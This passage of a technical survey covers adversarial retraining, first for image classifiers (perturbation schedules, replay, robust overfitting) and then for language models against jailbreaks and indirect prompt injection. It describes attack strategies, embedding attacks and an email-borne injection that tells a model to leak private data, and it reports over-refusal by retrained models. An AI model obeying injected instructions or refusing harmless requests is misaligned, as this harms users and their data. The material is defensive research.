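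For a pretrained model without robust training, the limit can stay at zero until validation accuracy levels off. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a rule that automatically starts raising the limit once validation accuracy has changed by less than 2% for five epochs. The limit then reaches its target at the end of training. With this rule, SWIN reached 84.2% clean accuracy and 38.4% robust accuracy on cars, and its robust accuracy was 4.8 points lower than with the manual schedule. Training spends almost no time at the full limit under this rule, so a team could start the rise at the same point but end it earlier.

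They also varied both ends of the rise. These are the results for SWIN on cars at 4/255:

| Limit leaves zero at epoch | Limit reaches target at epoch | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

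The recommended schedule runs from epoch 12 to 37, but reaching the target perturbation limit at epoch 30 instead raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. These are test-set results for one model and one dataset, so another team should use its own validation data to choose the epochs.

Under any schedule, the attack's step size has to shrink with the limit. At epoch 14 of the recommended schedule, the limit is 0.32/255, so a PGD step of 1/255 would overshoot the permitted region and land at its edge every time. Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack that adjusts its step size automatically. With ordinary PGD, the trainer can set the step to a fixed fraction of the current limit.

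Validation attacks should use the target perturbation limit throughout training. If they use the current limit instead, accuracy can fall even as the network becomes more robust, because the attacks can make larger changes each epoch. Accuracy can also be high early on, when the limit is still small, so choosing the best checkpoint by this measure may select a network that has never trained at the target limit.

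When the limit rises too fast, clean validation accuracy drops sharply and doesn't recover. In the extreme case, the limit jumped from zero to its full value at epoch 12, and accuracy fell to its starting level and stayed there. After a sharp drop, the team should return to a checkpoint from before it and spread the rise over more epochs. A smaller but lasting loss of clean accuracy is also a sign that the limit is rising too fast. With the rise starting at epoch 0, moving its end from epoch 30 to epoch 12 lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 67.7% and robust accuracy from 44.7% to 40.2%.

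If the limit rises too slowly, the problem is harder to notice because clean accuracy stays high. Robust accuracy at the target limit is low, and it may still be climbing when training ends. In the table, reaching the target at epoch 50 instead of epoch 30 changed clean accuracy by no more than two points but lowered robust accuracy by 11.5 points. The learning rate probably makes this worse. On the cosine schedule used in these experiments, it falls to about a sixth of its peak by epoch 37, so a network that first trains at the full limit after that can no longer change much. The team should then reach the target limit earlier, or keep the learning rate higher until the limit gets there.

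## Retraining without losing clean accuracy or earlier repairs

A schedule sets how hard the adversarial examples are at each stage. The team still has to decide which weights to start from, which layers to train, how fast to change them, what else to put in each batch and when to stop. These choices affect how much clean accuracy the network loses during a repair and whether the repair undoes earlier ones.

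### Setting up the run

Starting from the existing weights takes less computation than starting from random ones, and the network keeps much of what it has learned. If the weights came from ordinary training, the perturbation limit should rise gradually, as in Epsilon-Scheduling. If the weights are already robust, further training can make them less so. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, kept training a robust ImageNet network that another team had released, using the same settings, and its robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. A team that resumes training on a robust network therefore needs to measure robust accuracy from the first epoch.

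There is little evidence on which layers to retrain. Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, argue that the later layers memorize training examples while the earlier ones learn more general features. Their method, FOMO, periodically resets a random share of the weights in the last two layers, then retrains the network. This supports disturbing the later layers first, but it doesn't justify freezing the early ones, because if the early layers amplify a small change in the input, the later layers receive a large one. Training every layer is the safer default. A team with very few examples can train small added matrices instead, as DAC-LoRA does.

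Rice and colleagues found that dropping the learning rate suddenly at set epochs gave a higher peak in robust accuracy than any smoother schedule they tried, but they trained those networks from scratch. A run that starts from existing weights should begin at a lower rate, because a large early step can erase what the team wants to keep. The team has to find the right value on validation data.

Including clean images in the batch limits the loss of clean accuracy but does not prevent it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that clean accuracy still fell when batches included clean images. The bandit study's mixing ratio is too ambiguous to use as a guide, so the share of clean data also needs tuning.

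### A loop with new examples, replay and clean data

Replay means putting examples from earlier failure families back into training while the network is trained on a new family. The loop below combines replay with clean inputs and fresh attacks, where an attack is a search within whatever norm or semantic constraint applies to the input.

```
given: weights w, training set D, new family N,
       earlier families F1 ... Fm, a held-out set for each
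avg  = w
base = accuracy of w on held-out clean data
       and on each earlier family under attack
best = none

for each epoch:
    set the limit and attack strength from the schedule
    for each batch:
        clean  = 32 inputs from D, unaltered
        fresh  = 48 inputs from D, attacked against w
        new    = 24 inputs from N, attacked against w
        replay = 24 inputs, spread evenly over F1 ... Fm:
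                 half as stored, half attacked again
        replace altered inputs that fail their label check
        update w on the average loss over all 128 inputs
        avg = 0.995 * avg + 0.005 * w

    test avg on the held-out sets, with attacks at the target limit
    if clean accuracy and every earlier family stay close to base,
       and accuracy on N and on attacked data is the best so far:
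        best = avg
    stop if the target limit is in force and
       best has not changed for 10 epochs

return best (if none, keep the old network)
```

Half of the replayed inputs stay unchanged to preserve the exact repair. The other half go through a new attack, because stored examples become less useful as the weights change.

Suppose there are three earlier families, so each supplies eight of the 24 replayed inputs. Midway through training, the losses in a batch of 128 might look like this:

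| Part of the batch | Inputs | Average loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Training inputs under attack | 48 | 1.2 | 44% |
| New family | 24 | 2.0 | 37% |
| Earlier families | 24 | 0.6 | 11% |

Clean inputs make up a quarter of the batch but only 7% of the loss. If clean accuracy starts to fall, doubling the weight on the clean loss raises that share to 14%.

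If the new family has too few members, the network may memorize them. With 50,000 training inputs and 80 of them per batch, an epoch has 625 batches and draws 15,000 inputs from the new family. If the family has only 300 members, the network sees each one 50 times per epoch. The team should then generate more members or give the family fewer places in each batch. The split in the table is a starting point for tuning, and no published experiment has tested it.

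The tolerance for "close to base" depends on the size of the held-out sets. With 200 inputs and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a tolerance of one point would reject many good checkpoints by chance.

### Successive rounds of attack and repair

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested how well repairs last when an attacker responds to each one. The attacker tried to hide people from the YOLOv10b detector using adversarial patches, which are patterns placed on an object to keep a detector from finding it.

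They optimized a patch against the ordinary detector and trained the detector on images containing it. They then optimized a new patch against the retrained detector and trained it again, continuing for five rounds in total. They ran four versions of the experiment, adding either one or three new patches per round and either keeping earlier patches in the training data or dropping them.

During training, each person in an image had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. Bayer and colleagues warn that if patches are too common, the detector may treat them as part of a person and raise false alarms. If patches are too rare, the detector gains little robustness.

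They optimized four more patches per round and used them only for testing. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The original detector scored 0.59 on unaltered images and 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people, so any score below about 0.52 reflects the patch's pattern and not just the fact that it covers part of a person.

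When retraining used one new patch per round and no replay, the test patches lowered the score by up to 0.16 more than the grey squares did, and by 0.10 more on average. Every retrained detector withstood first-round patches better than the original did, but later patches did more damage on average. The score on unaltered images stayed at 0.58 or 0.59, so these repairs barely reduced clean performance.

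When Bayer and colleagues trained on three new patches per round without replaying earlier ones, earlier repairs weakened. Each of the first four retrained detectors withstood the patches from its own round better than the next round's detector withstood those same patches. This loss disappeared when they kept the earlier patches in training, whether they added one or three new patches per round.

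Each round of retraining gave only partial protection against the next round of patches. Replay preserved earlier repairs, and later detectors did better on average across patches from all rounds, but new patches optimized against a hardened detector still pushed its score below the grey-square level.

Replay also increased the number of different patches in training, so variety may explain part of its benefit. By the fifth round, the one-patch version was using five patches with replay and one without it. The experiment covered only one detector and one class, and it ran for few rounds because each patch took about three and a half hours to optimize.

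### Why clean accuracy falls

There are three main explanations for the loss of clean accuracy, and they make different predictions about more data and gentler schedules.

#### Accurate features may not be robust

Tsipras and colleagues prove that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time. A small attack cannot flip that feature. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label.

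Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses all the means, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only a separate, stronger feature scores 95% with or without the attack. In this example, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

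The conflict between the two accuracies comes from the data, so more examples would not remove it. A gentler schedule could only change the balance between them.

#### There may be too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows that correctly labelled extra examples can raise clean error even when a perfect, robust model exists. Suppose a linear model has true weights (1, 0.1, 1) and one training example, (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this example, and training that favours small weights gives (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1.1, changes the result to (0.55, 0.55, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.45, but the error in the second rises from 0.1 to 0.45. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, the expected squared error on clean inputs doubles from 1.1 to 2.2.

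The problem disappears with enough examples to determine every weight. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment supports this, since the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it when data was plentiful, most clearly on MNIST. Both experiments were limited by the size of existing datasets.

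A gentler schedule makes no difference in the linear model, because gradient descent that starts from zero weights reaches the same final weights whatever the order of the examples, provided it ends up fitting them all. The order can matter in a deep network, but this explanation gives no particular reason to expect a gentler schedule to help.

It suggests robust self-training as the remedy. An ordinary model labels extra unlabelled inputs, and the robust model learns to match those labels and resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone at every training-set size tested, with the largest gains at the smallest size.

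#### Training may miss a good solution

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart differently labelled images are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. This is far more than twice the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, so the regions of allowed perturbations around differently labelled images do not overlap. The other three datasets they examined were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

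If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class withstands every change of up to r, because the changed input is at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. This classifier is also smooth, meaning its scores change slowly between nearby inputs. The proof assumes complete knowledge of where each class lies, so it shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to learn one from a finite sample.

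Yang and colleagues conclude that training methods are to blame because they either fail to produce smooth functions or generalize poorly. Standard adversarial training and TRADES left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES and improved its clean and robust test accuracy. If they are right, more data should help by improving generalization, and a gentler schedule should help if it produces a smoother function.

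### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, accuracy on adversarial test examples (robust test accuracy) often peaks and then falls, whereas test accuracy in ordinary training usually keeps improving or holds steady. In a CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards.

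Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The trainer holds out some data, attacks it after every epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on it. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues chose a ResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% robust test accuracy, 0.2 points below the best checkpoint in the run. Training to the end with weight penalties or stronger image augmentation did no better than early stopping.

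Early stopping also changes how some schedules compare. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, slightly more than the published figure for TRADES. The standard WideResNet used as the baseline for the FOSC schedule and friendly adversarial training scored about 12 points lower under PGD-20, and neither method closed that gap without TRADES. The network designs differ slightly, and Rice and colleagues picked their early-stopped checkpoint by its test accuracy, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Crediting a schedule with a gain therefore requires comparing it with an early-stopped baseline.

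Weight averaging is another remedy. The loop above keeps a running average of the weights, which smooths out the changes from one update to the next. Ramkumar and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using PGD-20:

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
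| Weight averaging with distillation | 83.8% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Attacks on the weights as well as the inputs | 81.3% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| FOMO (resets and weight averaging) | 81.8% | 56.7% | 56.5% |

Distillation trains the network to match the predictions of other networks. Both methods that use averaging nearly eliminate the decline in robust accuracy, but each also uses another technique, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The standard network's clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.0% while its robust accuracy fell by eight points, so a team that tracked only clean accuracy would see an improvement.

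### Generated images

A common explanation for robust overfitting is that the training set is too small, and tests with generated images support it. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023; not the team behind the FOSC schedule) used a diffusion model to generate new, clean CIFAR-10 images of requested classes. The trainer attacks these images during training like any others. For their set of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

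In these tests, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were original. An epoch still contained 50,000 images, so generated data did not lengthen the training. All the networks are WideResNets trained for 400 epochs with TRADES, and the robust accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Generated images | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
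| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

At 500,000 images, robust overfitting had disappeared and early stopping no longer mattered. Adding more images helped little unless the network was larger or trained for longer. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

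Image quality also matters. One million poor images, made with five steps of the diffusion model, gave 57.8%, compared with 63.4% for images made with 20 steps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that the internal representations of diffusion models are partly robust, which may be why aligning a classifier with them adds to the benefit of the images.

These results support the explanations based on scarce data or poor generalization. With a million images generated by the diffusion model, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 9.0. The diffusion model had learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the gain required no new photographs. A conflict between features could still cause the remaining loss of clean accuracy.

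On CIFAR-10 WideResNets at 8/255, extra data improved robustness more than scheduling did. The probability-gap curriculum gained 1.1 points under AutoAttack and vulnerability-aware limits gained 2.2, while adding a million generated images gained nine without any change to the schedule. No experiment described here tests whether a schedule still helps once there is enough data to prevent overfitting.

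### Scale and its limits

RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, tracks progress on this task. Wang and colleagues set a record in 2023 with a larger WideResNet and 50 million generated images, reaching 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record to 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy with 500 million training samples. That was the best published result in mid-2024, and later entries may have passed it.

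Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of generated data, then fitted formulas to the results. They found from the formulas that the earlier record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more data with the same computation, scored about one point higher under AutoAttack.

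The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, three of the researchers labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using their labels and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their labelled class, and some clearly showed a different one. Excluding those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

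Three labellers from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack does not account for all their errors. Still, the finding qualifies the argument from class separation. Even if two CIFAR-10 photographs are far apart, a change of 8/255 can sometimes turn one into a picture of another class.

In preliminary checks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that training attacks can produce such images too. Earlier work they cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A perturbation limit that preserved labels in the first round of retraining may therefore be too large in a later one, so people need to check new samples of altered inputs as the network becomes more robust.

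## Retraining language models on discovered attacks

A language model that gives harmful instructions when someone disguises the request fails much as an image classifier does under attack. The disguise changes the wording but not the correct response, which is usually a refusal. Developers can collect such failures, generate more like them and retrain the model on both. They search for attacks, define errors and measure how much retraining harms ordinary use differently for text than for images.

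### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can change a pixel by 1/255, but it can't make small changes to text because there are no intermediate values between tokens. An attack on the text has to try substituting tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, and a common substitution attack runs the model hundreds of times per step.

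The correct output is a behaviour that many different responses can satisfy. Training therefore needs an example of a good response to each attack, and testing needs a judge, usually another model, to decide whether a response is harmful. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, depends on the judge. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) compared several judges and found that Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, raised almost no false alarms without an attack but became much less accurate under one.

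Two measures replace clean accuracy. The first is usefulness, which researchers often measure with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores written answers. The second is over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests.

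### Expanding a few observed attacks

When a new attack appears, the developer may have only one or two examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection so few examples can provide. They used six strategies for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect at least one successful example of each strategy.
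2. Have another language model summarize the strategy and write about 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. Add ordinary user requests, so that the defence also learns what to let through.
4. Adapt the defence to this data.
5. Test it on new harmful requests, using both the same strategies and altered versions, such as one with a different encoding.

The defences protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind an input guard, a separate classifier that screens requests before the model sees them. Peng and colleagues compared five ways to adapt:

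- fine-tune the guard on the expanded set
- write text patterns that match the attacks
- train a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- show the guard the five most similar known attacks with each request
- add a safety reminder to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the same strategies, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the altered versions. Success rates generally fell further when the defences were given more examples, although Peng and colleagues show those results mainly in plots.

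Most of the guard's improvement depended on the number of synthetic variants. When it trained only on repeated copies of the single observed examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, but the rate did not fall steadily as capability increased.

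Peng and colleagues acknowledge that many variants are not really attacks. In one published sample, the writing model was supposed to produce a dangerous request but wrote a question about how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. Training the guard to treat such a prompt as an attack teaches it to block harmless requests that use the same wording.

After fine-tuning, the guard refused only slightly more ordinary requests. However, its training data and the test requests both came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues had set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data unchanged. WildChat requests had also passed a filter for inappropriate content, so few are likely to resemble attacks. The test therefore shows little about how often the guard refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

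This method retrains the guard but not the language model, so the model is no better at resisting attacks that get past the guard. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues note that an attacker who knows how the defence adapts might find a way around it, and that responding after the fact is inadequate where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

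To retrain the language model itself, a developer needs new attacks at every update, and finding them by searching through tokens takes a great deal of computation. It takes less to search through embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so nobody could type such an attack, and the method depends on whether making the model robust to them also makes it robust to attacks in words.

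Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that much of it does. Each harmful prompt x in their training data has a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. An attack takes ten steps to find a change δ that makes ŷ more likely. The ℓ2 limit applies to each token separately and is 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, although the appendix lists 30% for two of the models. Their first method, CAT, then updates the model to minimize

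$$-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\,|\,x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u\,|\,x_u)$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third is the ordinary loss on a harmless request x_u with a good answer y_u, and CAT uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one. The second term has no lower bound, since the model can keep making the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues limit how far training can reduce this term because they found that models stopped answering harmless requests when it became very low.

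Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the model with its original version, whose probabilities are p₀:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(y\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y}\,|\,x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful one's is e², or about 7.4, times its value in the original model. Raising h further increases the loss, which discourages the model from drifting too far.

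Anyone implementing these methods should correct two of the printed formulas. The CAPO objective has a minus sign that would reward moving away from the target. The formula that limits the CAT losses almost stops learning above the cutoff, although its stated purpose is to do this below the cutoff.

An earlier method, R2D2, trains on attacks that optimize a string of tokens added to the request. R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model to produce each example, compared with 10 of each for CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives this reduction in computation as the reason for attacking embeddings.

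Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows attack success for the added-string attack and for PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column covers 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model and training | Added string | Rewriting (PAIR) | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Harmless requests answered |
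|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

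None of the CAT or CAPO models had trained on attacks made of real text, so every test attack was new to them. They all became more robust to added strings, but rewriting attacks still worked on Mistral and on Phi-3-Mini with CAT. Fine-tuning without any attack barely changed the results, so the perturbations produced the gain.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to added strings. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models, which is too few to justify using one test in place of the other.

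#### Where over-refusal hides

R2D2 scored well on MMLU but refused more than half of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Safety tests usually include the template, while benchmarks such as MMLU usually omit it, so the model receives differently formatted input in each. When the template was included, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. CAT did only somewhat better than R2D2 on this test, despite scoring much higher on the 40 harmless requests.

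The phrasing of the training data also matters. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, and R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It was also more likely to answer harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The model had partly learned to refuse a sentence pattern, the same kind of shortcut as detecting cones beside everything orange.

#### Latent adversarial training

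Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of, or as well as, its embeddings. The developer has to choose which layers to perturb, and *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* uses layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama3-8B. The search takes little compute because it is again continuous, but these perturbations are even further from anything an attacker could type.

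### Combining embedding attacks with rewritten prompts

*MixAT* (2025) rewrites a harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles, then runs an embedding attack that searches for the worst change within an ℓ2 limit around the rewritten version. Half of the batches start from rewritten requests and half from direct ones, because models trained mostly on rewrites became less robust to direct requests.

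Its main measure counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds, which is stricter than an average over attacks. Each table cell gives this combined success rate, followed by the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% / 98.8% | 90% / 98.0% | 100% / 98.8% |
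| CAT | 67.5% / 50.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| LAT | 97.5% / 93.2% | 67.5% / 84.4% | not tested |
| Rewritten prompts only | 77.5% / 94.0% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 100% / 92.0% |
| MixAT | 15.0% / 74.0% | 25.0% / 40.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

Models trained with MixAT were far more robust than those trained with either of the methods it combines, including against attacks not used in training. Attacks that add strings remained the main weakness, succeeding 7.5% to 22.5% of the time on these three models. Including some of these attacks in training lowered the combined attack success rate on Llama3 from 25% to 15%, but training took almost eight times as long.

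MixAT training harms ordinary use much more than the claim of a superior trade-off suggests. After training, Llama3 and Qwen2.5-32B refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. MT-Bench scores, here out of 100, fell from 73.3 to 55.6 on Llama3 and from 85.4 to 70.3 on Qwen. MMLU scores fell by less than two points on all three models, so a team that relied on MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

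With LAT, it can be hard to make a model robust without making it less useful. The LAT version in the table kept Zephyr useful but left it open to attack. Another version reduced the combined success rate to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A publicly released LAT version of Llama3 did better, with a 40% attack success rate and 63.6% of XSTest requests answered, but the MixAT team could not reproduce it from the public code.

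These comparisons are also less certain than they look in the tables. With 40 harmful requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. In MixAT's tests, PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against the released CAT version of Zephyr and 7.5% of the time against R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10% and 60%, which reverses the order of the two defences. The way an attack is run can therefore affect its success rate more than the choice of defence does.

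Stored attacks are less useful than fresh ones for retraining language models too. When MixAT generated all the training attacks against the original model, the combined success rate on Llama3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. On Zephyr it rose to 25%, from 12.5% according to the text or 15% according to the table.

CAT and MixAT both use LoRA, so a team can weaken or strengthen the repair after training by multiplying LoRA's added matrices by a constant. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of usefulness, while constants above 1 led to more over-refusal. A team can therefore use validation data to choose its trade-off between robustness and usefulness without another training run.

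### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) address over-refusal by adding harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They sampled 64 responses from the model to each of 5,000 attack prompts and had three other models judge them. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its responses that at least two judges called harmful. They dropped prompts that never succeeded, because there was nothing to correct, and prompts that always succeeded, because there was no safe response to learn from. This left about 2,400 prompts for each of two models. They then trained each model to answer each remaining prompt with one of its own safe responses.

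They compared training on the hardest half of these prompts with training on a random half, with and without an equal number of harmless look-alikes. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training prompts | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
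| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

After training on attacks alone, the model refused almost all harmless prompts that resembled attacks. A control model trained on ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4% of these look-alikes, so fine-tuning in general explains only a small part of the rise in refusals. Adding look-alikes to the training data reversed much of this rise but increased attack success by a few points, and the model still refused ordinary requests about three times as often as before retraining.

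Choosing the hardest prompts lowered attack success by 2.8 points in the mixed runs but raised refusal of look-alikes by 19 points. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern. A team might get a similar trade-off by using random prompts and fewer look-alikes, but Gupta and colleagues' main comparison does not include that combination.

### Repeated attack and retraining on Gemini

Language models that act for users can also be attacked through harmful instructions in the data they retrieve. For example, a user may ask for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to send private information to a stranger. The model should ignore that instruction and finish the summary, so a refusal would also be an error.

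Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind runs automated attacks continuously against successive versions of its Gemini models and retrains on what they find. For Gemini 2.5, the training data came from three steps:

1. Build varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, with invented private information in them.
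2. Attack the model automatically, then use the successful attacks as seeds for many thousands more.
3. Run the model on these attacks again with a warning against revealing private information. Keep the responses that resist the attack and carry out the user's request.

The third step produces training responses close to what the model would write anyway, which reduces the risk of damaging the model's other abilities. CAT instead trains on one fixed refusal sentence. Gemini's developers also applied reinforcement learning, which does not need training responses.

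The training data left out some tools entirely, much as a team holds back a failure family. It included email but not the calendar. The table compares attack success on Gemini 2.0 and the retrained Gemini 2.5, with each attack optimized against the model it targets. TAP and Actor-Critic write their attacks in natural language, while Beam Search optimizes strings of random tokens.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
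|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe an average reduction of about 47%, which in these figures is 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Resistance to random strings carried over fully to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly did. The two models also differ in many ways besides the retraining. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions made the natural-language attacks easier, so the retraining may have helped more than the table shows. Testing a Gemini 2.5 without the retraining would show how much it helped.

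Testing on old attacks would have made the retrained model look far more robust. On 1,799 prompts that were optimized against Gemini 2.0 and used tools absent from the retraining, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

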